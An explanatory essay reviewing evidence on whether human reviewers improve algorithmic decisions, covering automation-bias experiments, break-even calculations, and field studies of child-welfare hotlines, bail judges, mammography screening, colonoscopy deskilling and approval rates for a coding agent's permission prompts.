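In the second part of the argument, Green concluded that human oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". Suppose a city wants to buy a risk score that makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another. If the score decided cases by itself, the council would have to debate whether those mistakes were acceptable. Once the city promises that a caseworker will review every score, objections to the mistakes lose their force, although the caseworker may not be able to correct the mistakes. The city gets its software, the vendor can describe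 the score as only advice, and the caseworker can be blamed when it is wrong.

He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and that there is evidence its proposed form of human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the agency's justification and could reject it. The first step would probably have stopped Robodebt, because its averaging method was unsuitable no matter who reviewed the results.

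The proposal has drawbacks. A trial with a few motivated employees may not predict what happens after two years of heavy caseloads, so an agency could pass the test and still fail in practice. The proposal also requires evidence only for the new system. Caseworkers without software make mistakes too and can be prejudiced, and no one makes them prove their accuracy before they start. An agency that can't produce good evidence would have to keep its old procedure, which might be worse.

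Another reply is that a human check has a purpose besides accuracy. A person who loses a benefit has a claim to be heard by someone who can consider facts missing from the data, explain the decision and answer for it. The GDPR's right to human intervention reflects this idea. On this view, the person is owed the check even if it does not make decisions more accurate overall.

The reply supports a hearing for people who want one, but not a routine signature on every file, which gives nobody a hearing. It also doesn't justify using a flawed tool, because a right of appeal mostly helps the people who use it, and they may be few, as at Cigna. Green's test and a right to be heard are compatible, and an agency could reasonably be required to provide both.

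### Measuring oversight by the harm it prevents

If agencies must prove that human oversight works, they need a definition of effective oversight. In 2025 researchers in computing, psychology, law and philosophy discussed this at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre. The resulting definition, given in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), describes human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary, in order to reduce its risks sufficiently. Oversight is more effective the more it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

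"Deliberate" means that the organisation has given named people the job and trained them for it. Someone who happens to be nearby when the system fails is not an overseer. Several people can also share the work. In one example, an AI tool highlights possible bleeding on brain scans and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy. The first radiologist is primarily a user of the tool, and the senior radiologist and the safety officer are the overseers. Many promises of a human in the loop refer only to someone in the first radiologist's role.

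Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of success. Handover is the least demanding and requires a person to take over safely when the system fails. Error detection is the next level and requires the person to spot and override bad outputs. Synergy is the most demanding and requires people to overrule the system when, and only when, it is wrong, ideally so that the two together do better than either would alone.

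Suppose software wrongly refuses 1,000 benefit claims a year. Its reviewers restore 400 of them but wrongly refuse 150 claims that the software had approved. The total falls to 750, so the oversight works, but it reduces wrongful refusals by 250 rather than 400. If the reviewers had restored only 100 claims, the total would have risen to 1,050, and claimants would have been better off without the reviewers. In both cases, the reviewers could have every ability listed in Article 14(4). The agency could distinguish the cases only by checking a random sample of decisions that included undisputed ones. It would also have to weigh the severity of the errors, since losing a year's income is worse than losing €50.

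Regulators have not yet adopted a standard of this kind. In July 2026, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) described oversight as "not yet operationalized as a measurable requirement". The United Nations describes the panel as 40 experts from every region serving independently of governments and companies. The panel was writing about AI agents that increasingly direct other agents, and it found no concrete expectations for when people should intervene, which actions must be reversible or who is accountable. The finding does not cover weapons because the panel's mandate excludes military uses.

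The panel also warned that adding a reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the results. It recommended assigning people to tasks that involve high uncertainty, ethical judgement or a lot of context, and to tasks that software cannot yet check. For an agent that pays a company's invoices, a measurable rule might cap the sum it can send without approval, set the number of hours in which the company can reverse a payment, and name the manager who answers for mistakes. An inspector could check all three without judging how attentive anyone was.

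## Laboratory experiments on people who check AI advice

Laboratory researchers can count how many of a tool's mistakes a reviewer catches, because they pick the cases and often write the wrong answers themselves. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1990s, at first with simulated cockpits and more recently with medical scans and job applicants.

Researchers use the term "automation bias" for two kinds of failure. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it.

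### Wrong prompts and missing prompts in a cockpit

In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes on a desktop computer, as Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report to NASA. They kept the aircraft on course with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of the students also had an automated aid, which announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not.

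The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Both groups had the same gauges, so the difference came from having the aid. Students also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

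They did this even though they underrated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. A low opinion of a tool therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will check it. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of roughly 0.6.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The aid was right about 88 of the events, and its help with those outweighed the harm it did on the other 12. Taken alone, the 41% and the 65% would give the false impression that the students were better off without it.

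Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the alert system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots were also likely to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. An operator's honest account after an accident may therefore be a poor record of what the operator checked.

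### Whether experience protects radiologists

For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

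*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, breaks down the results by experience. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong, so they did much better with wrong suggestions but still misjudged more than half of those scans. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions overstates the harm done by the wrong ones, because part of it comes from the benefit of the right ones.

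### Rare errors

In both experiments the machine was wrong far more often than a good commercial system would be. This matters because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

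Wolfe's volunteers had no AI advice, so the experiment measured the effect of rarity without the effect of trusting a machine. Both effects probably apply to a reviewer whose software is right 99 times in 100, who would then catch a smaller share of its errors than Skitka's students did.

### Advice that fits a prejudice

People may also check advice carefully when it is unwelcome and accept it when it confirms what they already believed. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, cite Dutch experiments on this. Participants read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had.

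Participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. This suggests that software can help people justify a judgement they were already inclined to make. A later round with civil servants, soon after the childcare benefit scandal, did not find the same pattern, possibly because the scandal had made them more careful.

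Gaudeul and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested a related question on a larger scale. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. These people became the "job applicants" and "borrowers", and the researchers trained models to predict from their personal details who would do well. The "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" version left both details out.

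Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic AI. Their pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make professionals using the generic AI follow it any less than others followed the fair AI. Professionals without AI had slightly favoured women, but those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender difference but not the nationality bias. The Commission's researchers conclude in EU Policy Lab's summary (2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

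The professionals did not follow either AI closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, ignoring advice because it comes from software, and say they did not observe automation bias. This reluctance limited both the harm from the discriminatory AI and the benefit from the fair one.

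Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Their data support this only in a weak sense. People who said they preferred men or Germans chose them more often, but this tendency was equally strong whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

The professionals also had a financial reason to follow the generic AI, because it predicted performance better than the fair one. This is similar to their real jobs. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers from the experiment described their role as representing their employer and said they would not challenge company guidelines that conflicted with their own idea of fairness. An employer who relies on such people to stop discrimination would need to tell them that this is part of their job.

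### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

In a 2023 study run from Peking University Third Hospital, 40 clinicians read 200 scans for a torn knee ligament. Each clinician read every scan twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. In 45.5% of the mistakes they made with the AI's help, the AI was wrong and the clinician had read the same scan correctly without it. The study attributes these mistakes to automation bias. Bauer cites the figure to illustrate a problem with the AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias.

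Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI completely, particularly when it reported low confidence. The AI still misled them most often on scans where its stated confidence was 25%. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards believed that it had misled them.

But the 45.5% is a share of only 290 mistakes. The clinicians made about 1,020 mistakes in 8,000 readings without the AI and 290 with it. The AI corrected 833 of their mistakes and misled them 132 times. If it had eliminated every other kind of mistake, automation bias would have accounted for 100% of those left, even though patients would have been better off. Some of the 132 may also be ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same scan, since in about 60 readings where the AI was wrong, clinicians changed from a wrong answer without it to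 a right one with it.

More encouragingly, the published breakdown shows that the AI alone was right on about 91% of the scans and the clinicians alone on 87%, but together they were right on 96%. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy, and it means the clinicians were a useful check on the AI even though it misled them.

### When checking adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a tool decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 of them (5%) wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of the errors, leaving 300, but also wrongly overturns 3% of the 9,500 correct answers, adding 285. After the review there are 585 errors, 85 more than before.

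The general condition takes three numbers. Let e be the tool's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. After review, the error rate is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f. This is lower than e only if (1 − e)f is smaller than ec, or in other words if:

c/f > (1 − e)/e

At an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 19, so the reviewer must be at least 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one to break even. The reviewer in the example has a ratio of only 13. At an error rate of 1%, the break-even ratio is 99, so even a reviewer who caught every error would do net harm by overturning slightly more than 1% of the correct answers. More accurate tools therefore need more discerning reviewers, although the tools' rare errors are also harder to spot.

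The published results of three experiments are detailed enough to calculate these quantities.

| Reviewers | Tool's error rate | Errors corrected (c) | Right answers lost (f) | c/f | Break-even ratio | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the cockpit | 12% | 47% | 5.6% | 8.3 | 7.3 | 11.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 30% | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 38% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 30% | 46% | 18% | 2.6 | 2.3 | 29% |
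| Clinicians reading knee scans | 9% | 67% | 0.7% | about 95 | 10 | 3.6% |

The inexperienced radiologists would have done better to copy every suggestion. The students and the very experienced radiologists barely improved on the machine. The clinicians cut the machine's errors by more than half, mainly because they almost never turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. A "right answer lost" is not always a deliberate override, because a student busy with the joystick may have failed to press the button in time.

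The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the tool's 500 errors are all wrongful refusals of benefits and the reviewer's 285 are all payments to people who do not qualify. If a wrongful refusal counts twice as much as a wrongful payment, the tool alone causes 1,000 units of harm and the reviewed process 885, so the review is now worth having. If instead the tool's errors are all wrongful payments and the reviewer's are all wrongful refusals, review raises the harm from 500 to 870.

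One multiplies the break-even ratio by the harm from an added error divided by the harm from a corrected one. The ratio falls from 19 to 9.5 if an added error does half as much harm as a corrected one, and rises to 38 if it does twice as much. An agency that worries most about wrongful refusals could let its reviewers overturn only refusals, so that they could never take a benefit away from someone the software had approved.

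An agency can also send only some cases for review. Suppose the software marks 1,000 of the 10,000 cases as doubtful, and these contain 300 of the 500 errors. The error rate among them is 30%, and the break-even ratio drops to 2.3. The same reviewer would correct 120 errors and add 21, leaving 401 in total instead of 585. This works only if the software can identify its doubtful answers, and it does nothing about the 200 errors in the cases it didn't mark.

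### What 106 experiments show together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks scored in different ways, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

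People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, then, a human check made the best available decision-maker slightly worse, lowering performance to about the 41st percentile of what it achieved alone, if scores follow a bell curve.

The average conceals large differences. Where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks:

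| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI made the same share of errors in both tasks. In the hotel review task, the combined score fell to 69%, so people must have changed at least 5.5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. In the bird task, they corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Reviewers without that skill would lower accuracy most where the AI is much better than they are.

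The loss was also concentrated in decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options. When the task was to create something, such as text or images, the combination gained 0.19 on average. That gain might be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Approving a loan or a diagnosis is a decision, so a rule that requires human approval applies to the less favourable type of task.

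The collection ends in mid-2023, when few researchers had tested assistants based on large language models. The fluent, confident prose of these assistants might make their mistakes harder to doubt than a wrong number on a gauge, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. Models have improved greatly since then, so more reviewers are probably now in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews.

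The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a more recent study of over 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined the two were more accurate than people or AI alone, because people and AI tended to make different mistakes, which cancelled out. The result suggests that a person could give a separate opinion instead of approving the AI's. An overseer who sees the AI's answer first may form a less independent opinion.

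### Short sessions and small stakes

These experiments differ from real work in ways that could make people seem either less or more careful than they are on the job. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and missing a gauge put no one in danger. People may check more carefully when a patient or a claimant depends on them. But the Joint Research Centre's professionals made only 12 choices each, and a caseworker in the fourth hour of a shift may be much less alert. The knee study's clinicians looked for only one injury and could not examine the patients.

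Many participants in this research are also students or people hired online, although Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in results by type of participant. They did find that results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one tool in any one office, and the tool's owner would have to measure c and f there.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

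Explanations are the most popular remedy, but their results have been disappointing. Across the 106 experiments, they made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians using a systematically biased AI were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a gain small enough to be chance. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes another experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

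Confidence scores did no better in the pooled results. The knee study suggests a more effective use for them. Its researchers simulated withholding the software's diagnosis for the 16 scans on which it was most likely to mislead, leaving the clinicians to judge those alone. The misleading cases would have fallen from 132 to 77, but there would also have been 27 fewer corrections. Total mistakes would have fallen by 8.6%, from 290 to 265. The simulation used the clinicians' earlier answers, and the researchers have not shown that this approach works with new scans.

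Skitka ran a second cockpit experiment with 144 students, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. Some were told only that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that people trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but did not miss fewer events.

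One likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something specific to check. When the machine gives no instruction, they have to watch everything all the time.

In the same experiment, half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither this reminder nor working with a second person made a significant difference. Two reviewers who each miss 60% of errors would both miss only 36% if their misses were independent. But the students in each pair shared a screen, one of them also had multiplication problems to solve, and each may have relied on the other to watch. The result is evidence against putting two people in front of the same display, but the experiment did not test the AI Act's rule for biometric matches, which requires two people to confirm a match separately.

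Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to report feeling accountable. In either case, an organisation can't create that attitude just by recording someone as responsible.

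Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's is more promising than giving them explanations. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with making people wait for the advice and showing it only on request. As a group, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so staff allowed to choose their own software would probably not pick one of these. Answering first also takes longer, and someone with 3,000 files a day could meet the requirement by entering a guess.

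Planting known errors addresses the problem that real ones are rare. Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert and measure how many they find. An agency could likewise put known mistakes into its reviewers' files and measure directly what share they catch. It would also have to count the correct answers they overturn, because reviewers who expect more mistakes may become suspicious of everything. When a tool is right 99% of the time, a small rise in the rate of false alarms can cancel out the benefit of all the errors they catch.

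## Field studies of human oversight in courts, clinics, welfare agencies and software work

In August 2016 the child protection agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its hotline staff a computer-generated risk score for most of the families that callers reported. The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. The fault had accidentally created something close to a laboratory experiment, except that the participants were professionals and a mistake could leave a child in danger.

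### Hotline staff and the wrong scores

Hotline staff at a child welfare agency decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Software gives them a score from 1 to 20, which estimates from county records how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score was 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, though staff could still close it with a supervisor's approval. A fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, for instance when the records showed that a family had had earlier contact with the agency.

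De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced, excluding those the agency was legally required to investigate.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. If staff had followed the displayed score, the two shares would have been the same. In cases that should have had the mandatory label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Social workers then visited the investigated families. In the 11 to 15 range, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with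 15% of the others. This suggests that the hotline staff had picked out families with real problems.

They were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all the cases it labelled mandatory.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff did so well with the low scores because they had the details of the call, could open the county's records, where the correct history still appeared, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The students in Skitka's cockpit experiment also had a reliable source to check, their gauges, but still missed many of the events that the automated aid failed to announce. One likely reason for the difference is that hotline staff had to deal with the call to do their job, while the students could ignore the gauges and wait for the aid.

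This is probably the best field evidence for keeping a human in the loop, because the errors were real and nobody had warned the staff about them. One weakness is that a score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the recalculated score, whether or not it mispredicted what later happened to the child. The recalculation may also have used facts that the agency recorded after the call, such as a change in who it thought was responsible for the abuse. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected this to matter less than the false zeros.

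### When staff see the score last

A similar tool had much less influence on decisions in Douglas County, Colorado. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings at which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score and told them to discuss the report before looking at the score. The score changed the decision in only two cases, both times towards investigating.

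If the score matched the team's view, the caseworkers moved on. If it didn't, they looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong, for instance that it relied too much on a family's past. One team closed a report that scored 19. Some of their criticisms were sound, because the tool did ignore the details of the current report. But the caseworkers never raised these criticisms when they agreed with a score, even though the tool had ignored the same details. They also found middling scores useless, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number".

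In the laboratory, making people answer before they saw the AI's advice was one of the more promising ways to stop them accepting wrong advice. The Douglas County teams also reached their own judgment before seeing the tool's advice, and they seem to have disregarded good advice as well as bad. But the county had only just introduced the tool, and some caseworkers admitted they hadn't read the training materials, so they may have used it differently later.

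In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether such a tool helps children. In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, teams in another county could consult a risk score for some reported families but not others. About 170 workers took part, and they consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where they had it. Colorado hospital records showed 21% fewer admissions for injury among children in the group with the score, though the agency investigated the same share of families in both groups.

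The workers' notes suggest that they achieved this because the score summarised a family's history, which left more time to discuss what had recently changed. The result did not come from investigating more of the high-scoring children, so a manager who only counted how often workers followed the score could have concluded that it made no difference.

The trial compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not, so it measured the effect of giving workers the tool. It did not test whether workers with the tool did better than the tool alone, because that would have required letting the software decide by itself for some families, which was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated this from their data and concluded that workers with the tool probably did better.

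### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail judges in one large American city decide whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. They usually decide from a written report before the hearing, which tends to last less than five minutes. The report gives a recommendation and scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. The highest score for a new arrest leads to a recommendation to detain. Judges can overrule the algorithm's recommendation for any reason.

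Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 of these cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The 62 judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

It is hard to tell whether the judges were right. By law, judges in this city may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Researchers can look up what happened after a judge released someone, but when a judge jailed someone whom the algorithm would have released, they can't know what that person would have done if released.

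Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's shift system, which assigns judges to defendants more or less at random. Some judges release nearly everyone whose score is below a certain level, so the researchers could observe how that whole group behaves. Where no judge releases the whole group, they drew a line through the results of stricter and more lenient judges and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this at many score levels to estimate how much misconduct would occur if the algorithm released, for example, the safest 80% of defendants.

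They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Otherwise, a judge who jailed half of all defendants could look skilled just because fewer people were released and able to miss court.

Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher under the judges than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

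The better judges were much less likely than the others to have worked in law enforcement. They were no more experienced, and their politics and demographics were similar. They also seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

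The less skilled judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone who had been released before trial and then arrested for a serious violent crime, they released fewer of the other defendants who came before them, while the skilled judges did not become stricter. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that the less skilled judges' release rate fell by about 12 percentage points at its lowest point.

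Ten per cent of 62 judges is only about six people, so the link with law enforcement could be a coincidence. The court also could not easily limit discretion to its best judges. Angelova and colleagues estimated what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify those judges reliably.

Judges may also follow or ignore a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright argues that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone against the software's advice may get more of the blame if the release goes badly.

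Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so public pressure made the judges follow the algorithm more often without making their decisions noticeably more accurate.

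### What an override rate leaves out

The skilled and less skilled judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court that tracked only override rates could not have told the two groups of judges apart.

Suppose two benefit offices each use software that gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the staff in each office overrule it 100 times.

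| | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First office | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Second office | 20 | 80 | 160 |

Both offices have an override rate of 10%, but review removes more than half of the errors in the first office and adds 60 errors in the second. Review reduces errors only if staff are sufficiently more likely to overturn a wrong answer than a right one. The override rate doesn't measure this because it counts both kinds of overturned answer together.

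A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If caseworkers had followed Robodebt's averaging formula every time, their override rate would have been zero and the debts would still have been unlawful. Checking a random sample of outcomes can show whether staff were right to agree, but the bail study shows how hard this can be when the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome.

The judges' results agree with the pooled experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together did worse than the AI alone at tasks where the AI was better than people. Most of the judges, though expert in law, were not good at predicting arrests from a short report. The hotline staff had a caller's account of what was happening in the home, which the score did not include. This kind of outside information probably matters more than a reviewer's professional status. The professionals who reviewed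 the target in Minab lacked an older image of the school.

### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which scans need both. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022.

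In the AI group, one or two radiologists read each scan, depending on the risk score the software gave it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, which ran the trial. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
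| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that a doctor diagnoses before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Interval cancers are a good test of a sorting system because a tumour may later appear as one if the software wrongly treats the scan as low-risk and the single radiologist also misses it.

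The researchers tested whether the AI group's rate of interval cancers was no more than 20% higher than the control group's. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI met that limit, but the trial does not show that it reduced interval cancers. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. According to Nordic Life Science, the AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%, which matters because breast radiologists are in short supply.

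Based on the published rates, screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, while there were about 82 and 93 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Screening with AI therefore found some 75 to 80 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. Longer follow-up would be needed to know how much earlier detection helped these women.

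MASAI tested radiologists working with a good system that was usually right, so the trial's results don't contradict the laboratory finding that wrong suggestions mislead even very experienced radiologists. No group in the trial had the software read the scans alone, so it can't show how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists caught. The trial supports giving more human attention to riskier cases instead of the same amount to every case.

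### Doctors who got used to AI in Poland

Radiologists can correct software only if they can still read a scan themselves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors become worse at finding growths without AI after using it. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics installed software that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The software was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare how well doctors did without it before and after they became used to it.

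The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors with a higher rate prevent more cancers.

| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

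The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Detection with AI (third row) was no better than before the clinics installed the software, and possibly worse, although that difference was not statistically significant. A comparison limited to the period after installation would have suggested that AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had already become used to it.

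Something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The patients in the two periods were different, and the doctors may have been busier. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but couldn't adjust for everything, and they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of another colonoscopy study "a reassuring signal".

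Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without AI because they had got used to its help. That might be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill, but the patients examined on those days would be no better off.

Either way, the person becomes a weaker check on the machine. Suppose software misses 20 of 100 growths and the doctor finds half of those, leaving 10. If the doctor's ability to find growths without help falls by a fifth, roughly the relative drop in Poland, the doctor finds eight of the 20 and leaves 12. Missed growths rise by 20%, although the software is as good as before. If the software breaks down, the doctor's reduced ability affects the search for all 100 growths.

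The effect could be worse for people who never worked without AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether hotline staff hired after the score was introduced would do as well as their predecessors. An agency might introduce a tool, measure how well its experienced staff oversee it, and still rely on that result ten years later, when most of them have left. Regular work without the tool would help staff maintain their skills and would show whether those skills were declining.

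### Approving every step of a software agent

A programmer who supervises an AI agent may have to check hundreds of actions in one task. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, normally asks permission before it changes a file or runs a command. Anthropic said in March 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests. Like an override rate, this figure is ambiguous, because most requests may be harmless or users may have stopped reading them.

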